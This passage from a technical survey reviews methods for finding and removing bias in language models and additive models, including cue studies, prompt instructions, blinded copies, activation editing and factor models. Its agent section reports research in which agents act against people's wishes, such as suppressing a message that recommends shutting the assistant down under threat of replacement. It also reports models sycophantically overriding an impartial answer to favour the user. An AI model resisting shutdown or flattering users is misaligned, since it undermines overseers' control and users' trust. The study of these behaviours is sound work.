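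The direction of the bias also depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 on the three kinds of advice, giving nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least one cue showed a statistically clear advantage for Black users while another showed a clear disadvantage. Cues for gender also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These percentages measure disagreement between cues rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

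One reason is that the models often do not infer the intended group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the user's race from prompts with a Black cue, the share of "Black" answers varied widely.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit note | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

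The other reason is that adding a cue also changes other features of the prompt. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and raises its reading level, while translation into dialect lowers the reading level. Reading level was a predictor of the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. OLMo2-7B never predicted "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. A model can therefore treat speakers of a dialect differently even if it shows no sign of associating the dialect with race.

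Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that occur in real use and reporting the result for each one. Names are an obvious cue for a tool that screens job applications, because applicants put them on their CVs, but dialect may be more relevant for a chatbot. The newest model identified in these studies of race and gender is GPT-5.2, from 2025, so their findings may not hold for later models.

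### Prompts that look like a test

The text around an attribute can also reveal that the question is about bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested this with a 2 × 2 design that varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. They asked six openly available models, including Phi-3-small, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, which pronoun they would use for a person with a physical attribute such as long hair.

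To compare two versions of a prompt, they calculated how much probability moved between "he", "she" and "they":

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

Here $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the probabilities of pronoun $g$ under the two versions. For example, if "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, "they" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and "she" stays at 0.2, then $D$ is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means all the probability moved.

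For most models, the average over both features was about 0.5. Mentioning gender had the larger effect, around 0.6 for most models, though it barely affected LLaMA-3.1-8B. "He" consistently became less likely and "they" more likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the measured bias changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

Part of this shift may arise because the prompts ask different questions. In one task, the version that doesn't mention gender asks for the first "word" that comes to mind, while the other asks for a "gendered pronoun". Gao and Kreiss caution against concluding that the models know they are being tested. They think prompts from bias tests may instead resemble training texts in which neutral language is common. In either case, a low bias score on an obvious test is weak evidence about bias in ordinary use. Adding realistic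 detail can also reveal a bias that a bare prompt misses, as the next section shows for hiring.

The published scores average the effect of each feature over versions with and without the other, so they do not show whether mentioning gender matters more when there is also an instruction. The 2 × 2 design makes it possible to calculate this for the tasks that include all four versions.

### Varying an agent's situation

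An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account, instead of only answering questions. Researchers can vary an agent's situation in the same way as they vary a person's attributes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, looked for features of a situation that make agents act against people's wishes. In one of its 11 simulated settings, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and could suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

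The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they affect whether misbehaviour would serve the agent's goals, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and the company's. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. Each factor has between two and eight values, giving about 7.4 million combinations per setting. This was far too many to test in full, so the researchers chose each factor's value at random, independently of the others. They collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 language models, or roughly 2,400 for each model in each setting.

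They analysed the results with an additive model of the log-odds of misbehaviour, which has one term for each factor and a separate constant for each model and setting. The factors with the largest effects were:

- an instruction to pursue a goal
- a conflict between the agent's goal and people's goals
- an explicit instruction not to do things people would disapprove of
- instructions to act independently or to consult people

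Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, but individual models varied considerably.

The analysis has no interaction terms, which is a serious limitation here because strategic behaviour should depend on combinations of factors. An agent that wants to avoid replacement has a reason to suppress a message only if there is a threat and suppressing the message would work. Suppose the two conditions together add 2 to the log-odds of misbehaviour and neither has any effect alone. If each condition holds in half the runs, the additive model would give each an effect of roughly 1. It would predict more misbehaviour from a threat even when suppressing the message is useless. Järviniemi and colleagues have released their code and transcripts, so others could test the 66 pairs of factors for interactions.

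Another difficulty is that the agents rarely misbehaved. The first versions of the settings typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to change them until some appeared. Such changes can create a false effect. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the agent misbehaves and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the adjustments were selected to work with that exact text. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

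*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) gives evidence that such factors interact. It reports the rate at which the model qwen3-235b misbehaved as an agent when one factor at a time was changed from a baseline. In a preliminary experiment, the baseline had high stakes, an explicit goal and strict feedback that immediately blocked forbidden actions, and the rate was 79.7%. Making the goal implicit lowered the rate to 61.7%, while making the feedback less strict raised it to 90.8%. The main experiment used the less strict feedback in its baseline, and the other factors had different effects there.

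Some of that difference could come from measuring effects in percentage points. The implicit goal lowers the log-odds by 0.89 from the first baseline. The same change from 90.8% would give about 80%, a drop of 11 points instead of 18, with no interaction on the log-odds scale. Researchers would have to compare the effects in log-odds to separate the two explanations.

### Letting a program propose the attributes

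In all these studies, people decided which attributes to vary, so they could only find effects that someone had thought to look for. A language model could propose further candidates, for example after reading prompts that received unexpectedly different answers. A sound procedure would have four steps:

1. Let the language model propose attributes using one set of prompts.
2. Write each attribute into strict templates for a second set of scenarios that played no part in the proposals.
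3. Measure its effect alone and together with the attributes already under study.
4. Tighten the threshold for significance to allow for the number of attributes tested.

The second set of scenarios prevents the same kind of false effect as in the agent study. The last step is needed because a test at the usual 5% level would flag about five of 100 irrelevant attributes by chance.

People would still need to check the proposals. Tamkin and colleagues rejected 26 of the 96 scenarios their language model proposed, and Christian and Mazor later excluded five of the remaining 70. In Liu and Yang's audits of clinical models, most of the problems the language model reported also failed their checks.

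## How is an unwanted dependence removed from a language model?

A language model has no shape functions to edit, and retraining a large one is expensive. Four remedies leave its trained weights unchanged.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The wording of the prompt | Control of the prompt |
| Blinding | The information behind the answer | A correct redaction and an extra run of the model |
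| Activation editing | The numbers the model computes as it reads | Access to the model's internals |
| Factor model | The part of the system that makes the decision | Dozens of runs per case |

### Telling the model to ignore an attribute

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to use race or gender. Christian and Mazor tested several such sentences on their 520 prompts. A fully effective instruction would make the model answer as it does to the blind version of the scenario, which mentions neither attribute. The table gives the average absolute gap between the two answers in log-odds.

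| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

In the last row, the conversation contained the full scenario, a redacted copy, and an instruction to think only about the copy. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones.

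The instructions reduced the average differences between groups. With the first three, both models still favoured Black people. Qwen also still favoured women when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if it did not know them. With the last instruction in the table, no significant difference remained. An instruction can make a model treat groups more equally and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a model's answer to a loan application has log-odds of −1 when it is blind to gender, 0 for a man and −2 for a woman. If an instruction moves the answers for the man and the woman to +3, the model treats them alike but approves a loan that it would have refused when blind. Christian and Mazor similarly found that asking for the answer the model would have given without knowing race and gender made "yes" much more likely, particularly where the blind answer was "no".

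Adding an instruction also changes the wording of the question, which may explain some of the wider gap. A large gap does not always change the decision, because log-odds of 3 and 12 both mean "yes". But some effects changed direction. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction and women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it did not know. In the same scenario, Qwen favoured women by 0.22 without an instruction and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

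Prompt changes were also unreliable in a larger test on hiring. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns and asked whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and how much to pay. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most models offered them slightly less pay. Neither asking for reasons nor adding a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced the bias.

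The added sentence sometimes created a difference. GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by pronoun with the basic prompt (p = 0.26), but they did with the added sentence (p < $10^{-80}$). The sentence asked for a "fair and unbiased" evaluation, but a model may treat the word "diversity" in it as a reason to favour some candidates. Asking for reasons had the side effect of lowering the hiring rate by 15–40%.

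Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias as one minus the p-value, which depends on both the number of prompts and the size of the difference. Their tally therefore shows whether a prompt made a difference harder to detect, which is not quite the same as making it smaller. The work comes from a 2024 thesis, and the models tested, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are several generations old. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 also have successors, which may respond differently to the same instructions.

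### Asking a blind copy

A company that writes its own prompts can delete race and gender from them, but in a conversation the model has often already received this information. Christian and Mazor therefore gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. A model can remove race and gender from the scenario, send the redacted version to the copy, and base its own answer on the copy's.

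Left to themselves, the models used the tool only some of the time and often redacted badly.

| Instruction | Used the tool: Qwen, GPT-4.1 | Left gendered pronouns in the request: Qwen, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore race and gender | 30%, 24% | 78%, 33% |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 8%, 35% | 65%, 18% |

When told not to discriminate, the models almost never used it. GPT-4.1 always removed explicit mentions of race and gender. Qwen left race in 7–8% of its requests and gender in 10–16%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, even though the copy could not see the rest of the conversation.

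For the main test, Christian and Mazor supplied correct redactions themselves. They then measured how the model answered after it saw each possible reply from the copy. If the copy answers "yes" with probability $q$, and the model answers "yes" with probability $a$ after a "yes" and $c$ after a "no", then

$$P(\text{yes}) = q\,a + (1-q)\,c$$

For example, if $q$ is 0.7, $a$ is 0.95 and $c$ is 0.1, the result is 0.695, almost the same as the blind answer. If the model ignored the copy, $a$ and $c$ would be equal and $q$ would have no effect.

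With all three instructions, both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blind answers than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. The models had good blind answers to work from, and the improvement would probably be much smaller if they relied on their own redactions.

In a second experiment, Christian and Mazor had the model read both sides of 60 disputes between the user and another person, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning, and choose a side. They report exactly how often it agreed with the copy. Changing only which account belonged to the user moved the log-odds by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. When told not to favour the user, GPT-4.1 favoured the other person by 5.94.

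In the blind version, the two sides were labelled with random letters, such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 79% of cases, and did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). Qwen showed the same tendency, although its published overall rate (85%) is inconsistent with its rates in the two cases (94% and 89%). The bias towards the user was much smaller than with instructions alone, but it did not disappear.

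Christian and Mazor describe these overrides as knowing sycophancy because the model had already seen an impartial answer. The difference in rates shows that the user's identity still affected the decision, but it is weaker evidence of intent, since the labelled accounts were still in the prompt and could have influenced the model in the same way as before.

This method leaves a record for auditors, who can read the redacted prompt and the copy's reply and see when the model overrode that reply. But it needs an extra run, which slows the answer, and the redaction has to cover every clue to the hidden attribute. A résumé without a name or pronouns, for example, may still mention a college that most readers associate with one racial group.

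### Bias that returns with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied how language models screen job applications, a task companies already use them for. They changed the names and pronouns on more than 100 real information technology résumés so that each appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

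The instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, as they had in earlier research. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to reason briefly before answering, or to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

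| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Details about Meta, yes or no | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Details about Meta, with reasoning | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Details about Meta, with reasoning, top 10% only | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The Claude column shows results for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the others. The largest average difference was 12 points, for the openly available model Mistral Small 24B. With single instructions, the difference reached 15 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

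The parts of the prompt interact. Asking for reasoning removed most of the bias caused by the company details, but the selective criterion brought much of it back. An engineer who tested each change separately could not have predicted this.

Part of the increase comes from measuring the difference in percentage points. The same difference in log-odds produces more percentage points when acceptance rates are near 50%, and Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt but only 40% with the details about Meta. Adding those details increased its racial difference from about 0.17 to 0.49 in log-odds, a threefold increase, compared with a sixfold increase in percentage points.

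The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender as a factor when they searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model accepted one of these under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. It mentioned the candidate's military background and the résumé's poor format in both answers, but treated them as reasons for rejection only for Baker.

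The researchers also looked for warning signs inside the models. Models with more internal features related to race or gender seemed to become more biased when given realistic prompts, but the sample was small. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

The remedy that Karvonen and Marks propose changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. It relies on an earlier finding that many concepts correspond to a direction in these lists. Moving an activation one way along the direction for gender, for instance, makes the text look more male to later layers, and moving it the other way makes it look more female. The procedure for race is as follows:

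1. Run the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people. At each layer, average the activations of each group to get $r_W$ and $r_B$.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by that number's standard deviation, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Measure how far each average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint: $b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_W \cdot u + r_B \cdot u)$.
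4. While the model reads a résumé, shift every activation $v$ along $u$ until it lies at the midpoint: $v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$.

The program does this for every token at every layer and makes the same kind of shift for gender.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1. If $r_W$ is (5, 3) and $r_B$ is (2, −1), the difference is (3, 4) and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 5.4 and 0.4 along this direction, so the midpoint is 2.9. Now suppose one résumé produces the activation (4, 5) with a typically White name and (1, 1) with a typically Black name. These lie at 6.4 and 1.4. Moving either to 2.9 gives (1.9, 2.2), so later layers receive the same activation for both versions.

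A simpler edit would set the component along $u$ to zero. In the example, zero lies below both groups' averages, so the edit would give the model values that seldom occur. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, some models, such as Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. Deleting an uncentred term from an additive model causes a similar problem.

They calculated the directions from the short decision scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues but tested the edit on résumés, which are quite different. If the scenarios for different groups also differed in wording, as Christian and Mazor found in the published prompts, the directions would include some of that difference.

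The table shows the results for the prompts with details about Meta. Positive differences favour Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial difference, before and after (points) | Candidates accepted, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 39.7%, 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% | −0.48 |
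| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 83.1%, 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 53.5%, 67.0% | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. For Gemma-3 12B, the remaining differences ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates to 2.7 points in favour of White candidates. Across all the tests, the largest differences in a single run were 4.5 points for race and 5.4 points for gender. That gender difference was 3.6 points before the edit. With so few résumés, some of this variation is due to chance.

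The changes in acceptance rates are harder to dismiss. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting the bias, but that alone should leave both groups between their old rates. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates; afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Mistral went from 34% and 46% to about 33% of both. The edit made the groups' rates equal, but it also made Gemma more lenient and Mistral stricter. In simple prompts, the acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

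### College names and what the edit leaves behind

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and pronouns and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. Redacting explicit mentions of race would not have prevented this, because the college is a proxy for race.

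The edit reduced the differences to 1.0 point for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma-3 12B, and both models now favoured the mostly White colleges. Shifting activations along the directions removed most of the original effect, even though the directions came from scenarios that did not involve these colleges. This suggests that the models had mostly been responding to race, rather than to other differences between the colleges such as prestige or location.

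The edit leaves some information that later layers could use to tell the groups apart, partly because step 2 divides by standard deviations. This division turns $u$ away from the line between the two group averages, so moving activations along $u$ does not bring the averages fully together. In the example above, if the second number had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the averages would still differ by (−0.92, 1.38) after the edit, about a third of their original distance.

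A joint effect of race and gender can also survive the edit because it cancels out in the averages for each race and each gender. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for Black women and White men, and −1 for Black men and White women. If the four groups are equally common, the number averages zero for each race and each gender, so neither direction would include it and the edit would leave it unchanged. The model could still treat Black women and White men differently from Black men and White women. The published interview rates might not show this, because they list race and gender separately. Karvonen and Marks leave such combinations to future work, along with other racial groups, age and disability.

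According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan had weaker results, roughly halving the racial bias of two smaller models and transferring poorly between prompt templates. Their own edit transferred better, but they tried it only on the four open models because it needs access to the activations. Gemma-2 was already a generation behind Gemma-3. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Claude models only with prompts, and those models have since been superseded. Applying the edit to a newer model requires calculating new directions and repeating the tests.

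### Moving the decision into a small model

The fourth remedy takes the final decision away from the language model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, use the language model to build a small model that people can read and edit. For a loan decision, the procedure is:

1. Ask the language model to describe situations that would lead to approval or refusal, and summarise them as yes/no factors, such as stable employment.
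2. Give it combinations of factors and ask how likely approval is, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". With up to eight factors, the program tries every combination. With more, it tries 256 random ones.
3. Fit the small model to these answers.
4. For a new applicant, ask the language model to mark each factor as favourable, unfavourable or unknown. Have it fill in the unknown factors 50 times, and average the small model's predictions.

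The small model is the additive model with pair terms from the first section, with the language model's answers as its training data:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}\, x_j x_k$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the factor is favourable and 0 if it is not. The program also has to learn what number each phrase stands for, which it does by alternating between two steps. It first estimates the true value for each combination. For example, if the small model predicts 0.6 for a combination that the language model rated "likely", and "likely" currently stands for 0.8, the estimate is about 0.7. It then adjusts both the small model and the number for each phrase to fit these estimates better.

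He and colleagues tested IDEA on stock movements, credit risk and three kinds of reasoning task. Qwen-3-32B averaged 78.6% accuracy with the method and 73.2% when asked directly. The larger GPT-5.2 reached 77.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Without pair terms, IDEA's average accuracy fell to 71.0%. Its accuracy on stock movements fell the most, from 69.3% to 51.7%. With smaller versions of Qwen-3, leaving out the pair terms lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

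To exclude a factor, an editor sets its coefficient $b_j$ and all its pair terms to zero. The formula guarantees that the factor then has no effect in the small model. He et al. compared this edit with written instructions to ignore a factor, using everyday reasoning tasks. They did not test race or gender. The instructions reduced the factor's effect by only 6–43% in Qwen-3 models, which are newer than the models Christian and Mazor tested.

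The factors are not centred, so deleting one also shifts the average log-odds, just as deleting an uncentred asthma term would have. In one credit model, a good credit history had a coefficient of +1.43. Ignoring pair terms, deleting that factor would lower the log-odds of approval by 1.43 for every applicant with a good history. IDEA has a separate editing mode that preserves the average log-odds and lets an expert specify, for example, that one factor should matter three times as much as another.

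In a test with human experts, He and colleagues selected 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong. The experts removed factors they considered irrelevant or added missing ones, which corrected 38 of the errors. Giving the same advice in words to a model that reasons in writing corrected 12. The sample contained only errors, so the test could not measure how many correct predictions the same edits would have made wrong. In the Christchurch earthquake model, expert edits introduced more errors than they corrected.

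The list of factors can also be incomplete. Three credit analysts listed nine factors for the credit data. The language model listed seven, six of which matched the analysts' factors. It left out the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these improved accuracy by 2.3%. The method is also slow. With Qwen-3-8B, a prediction took 18.4 seconds, or about 5 with parallel requests, compared with 0.8 for a direct answer.

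He and colleagues inspected the factors for 300 cases and found none that were biased or spurious. But checking the factors cannot rule out bias, because the language model still reads the whole application in step 4. If it is more likely to mark employment as stable for a man than for a woman with the same job history, gender affects the decision even though no factor mentions it. The same can happen when it fills in unknown factors, such as income. In a human check on reasoning tasks, Qwen-3-32B marked 86% of factors correctly, so it does make errors, and some could depend on gender. An analyst could test for this by running step 4 on applications that differ only in race and gender and comparing the marks.

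## What can this kind of inspection miss or get wrong?

Every repair so far began with someone looking at how a model's output changes and deciding what the change means. That decision can be wrong even if the plot is accurate. The plot describes the model, which may differ from the world, and an equally accurate model may produce a different plot. The cause of an effect may not be among the inputs. People also sometimes miss a fault that is visible in the plot.

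### Reading the model as the world

A model's output can change with an input even when changing that input in reality would not change the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to train a model that estimates how many hours they studied. The estimate would rise with the grade, but giving a student a few extra points would not change how long they had studied.

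They also show when partial dependence answers the second question. Its formula is the same as back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

$$E[Y \mid \text{do}(x_j = v)] = E_{x_{-j}}\big[\,E[Y \mid x_j = v,\, x_{-j}]\,\big]$$

The left side is the average outcome $Y$ if someone set $x_j$ to $v$ for everybody. If the model accurately estimates the expected outcome, the right side is the partial dependence of $x_j$ at $v$. The two sides are equal if the other inputs meet two conditions:

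1. None of them is a consequence of $x_j$.
2. Together they block every back-door path, which usually means that they account for all the common causes of $x_j$ and the outcome.

Adding inputs does not always help with the second condition. If two causes affect an input, comparing only cases with the same value of that input can create an association between the causes.

The asthma effect in the pneumonia model fails the first condition because asthma causes wheezing, which is another input. It would also fail the second if an unrecorded factor, such as air pollution, contributed to both asthma and deaths from pneumonia. The missing information on treatment violates neither condition, because treatment is a consequence of asthma, not a common cause of asthma and death. But it creates a different problem, which an example with invented death rates shows.

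| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 11% | 6% |
| Asthma | 20% | 8% |

Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to all patients with asthma and to nobody else, and 8% of patients with asthma die, compared with 11% of those without. A model without treatment as an input then learns that asthma lowers the risk of death by 3 percentage points. At best, this is the total effect of asthma, which includes the benefit of the extra care. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of asthma when care stays the same. In this example, asthma raises the risk by 9 points under ordinary care.

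Recording the treatment would not be enough in this example, because the data would cover only two of the four cells and the model would have to extrapolate the 20%. In a real hospital, some asthmatic patients probably received ordinary care, but doctors may have chosen it for them because they were less ill. The data would then also have to include a good measure of how ill each patient was.

Total and direct effects can have opposite signs in other data too. Zhao and Hastie trained a random forest on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. In the raw data, houses far from the main employment centres cost more. But in the ICE curves, the predicted price fell with distance, mainly very close to the centres, so buyers may pay more for a central location, all else being equal. Zhao and Hastie suggest that city districts were cheaper for other reasons, such as crime.

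One remedy is to state the assumed causal relationships between inputs and use them to draw the plot. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes a total dependence plot, in which changing one input also changes the inputs that depend on it, as in the CAFÉ test. It also proves that ordinary partial dependence plots show a direct effect, since the other inputs keep their recorded values. Both plots still describe the model's output. The total dependence plot also requires a causal model, which *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes can be hard to establish in practice. Zhao and Hastie treat a plot as a source of causal hypotheses to test with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

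### Equally accurate models with different curves

Zhao and Hastie also plotted how a car's acceleration affects its predicted fuel economy, using three algorithms trained on the same 398 cars. The effect was small in all three, but its direction differed among them.

Additive models disagree in the same way, even though anyone can read their curves directly. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained several kinds on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict whether they would reoffend. Three of the models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, and each model's AUC varied by about 0.015 between runs. Race had a strong effect in a model built from splines but almost none in a sparse model built from trees. The spline model also predicted a much higher risk for people who had spent longer in jail, while a third model showed no effect of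 time in jail.

The sparse model differs from an ordinary EBM only in how it chooses the input for the next tree. An EBM takes each input in turn, so even a weak input can be used to reduce the remaining error, while the sparse model always picks the input that reduces the error most. Race had a modest effect compared with the other inputs, and correlated inputs had probably absorbed part of that effect before race might have been picked. A flat curve for race therefore does not show that the predictions are free of racial bias.

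Chang and colleagues found that the sparse version was also less accurate for some small groups. Its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than the EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. This could be chance, since there were only 31 of them. The error was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Census data on income provide somewhat better evidence. The sparse model's error was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census listed as "Other".

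Chang and colleagues recommend the ordinary EBM for finding bias because it spreads effects over more inputs. This is sensible advice for a first look, although Caruana, whose group developed the method, is a coauthor. They acknowledge there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes.

Newer algorithms have not made the choice easier. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) used data about deaths in intensive care to compare an EBM with three additive models built from neural networks. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.832 to 0.835, and this difference is again much smaller than the variation between runs.

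Accuracy does help in one case, when the curves leave out interactions. Xiong and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome followed a wave along $x_1$, and a second input determined whether the wave was upside down. A neural additive model without pair terms learned almost a straight line for $x_1$, because the two waves cancelled out. The curve looks plausible, but the model's errors are large, and a more flexible model would make smaller ones. On California house prices, the typical error was 0.559 for an EBM without pair terms, 0.492 with them and 0.443 for boosted trees. A gap like this suggests that some interactions are missing. Even if there is no gap, several sets of curves may still fit.

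### Concurvity

Correlated inputs are one reason why different curves can fit equally well. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, discuss a more general problem called concurvity, in which some curve of one input is nearly equal to a sum of curves of the others:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j)$$

If a function $h_i$ of one input nearly equals the sum of functions $h_j$ of other inputs throughout the data, one can add any multiple of $h_i$ to the first input's shape function and subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the others. This can completely change the plots while barely changing the predictions.

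For example, suppose a model predicts a city's extra ambulance calls from two inputs. The first, $t$, is the day's temperature minus a comfortable temperature, and takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The second, $e$, is electricity demand. People use more electricity in both cold and hot weather, and in this data $e = t^2$ every day. These three models make identical predictions for those days.

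| Model | Curve for temperature | Curve for electricity | Prediction at $t = 2$ | Prediction with the electricity term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $e$ | 4 | 2 |
| B | $t^2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | $-t^2$ | $2e$ | 4 | 0 |

In model A, temperature has no effect. In model B, extreme temperatures are dangerous, and in model C they appear protective. The last column shows the result of centring the electricity term and then deleting it. This edit has no effect on model B, halves model A's prediction and reduces model C's to zero. The models' predictions would also differ if the city installed more efficient heating, because $e$ would no longer equal $t^2$. Checking for correlation would not reveal the problem, since the ordinary correlation between $t$ and $e$ in these data is exactly zero.

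Zhang and colleagues show a less extreme case with simulated data. The outcome depended directly on three inputs, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and $X_5$ was roughly the square of another input, $X_3$. A model trained on the three direct inputs had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$ raised the error to only 0.539, an increase smaller than the variation between runs. Someone who had trained only the second model would see a clear effect of $X_3$ and no sign of $X_5$.

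Some training methods penalise correlation between the fitted curves. If two inputs are identical, such a method arbitrarily keeps one and drops the other. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so it remained hard to tell what each input contributed.

They conclude that experts should see several good models instead of one. A flat curve for race in one model proves little if another, equally accurate model shows a strong effect. Comparing the models shows the editor where the data are not enough to determine which one is right and outside knowledge is needed.

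### Effects spread over a group of inputs

An EBM splits the effect of identical inputs evenly between them. This avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but makes each input look less important. An effect of 1 point of log-odds split among 20 similar inputs appears as 20 curves of 0.05 each, and a reviewer who sorts the terms by size may never reach them.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose adding up the curves of a group $G$ before measuring their size. For $N$ training records, the importance of the group is

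$$I_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij})\Big|$$

If two identical inputs each contribute +0.5 for half the records and −0.5 for the rest, each has an importance of 0.5 and the pair has an importance of 1. If their contributions instead always have opposite signs, the pair's importance is 0. The analyst can define groups after seeing the model and calculate their importance without retraining. As written, the formula covers only single-input curves, so pair terms need a separate check.

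Bosschieter and colleagues ranked single inputs and groups of inputs by importance in a model that identifies symptoms of depression in people aged 12 to 18. The model used 154 inputs in nine groups. The most important single input was emotional stability, but five groups ranked above it. The highest-ranked group was life events and trauma, although only five of its inputs were among the top 20 single inputs. A group can rank high even if leaving it out of training would barely reduce accuracy. A model trained on only the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, because the other six mostly repeated the same information.

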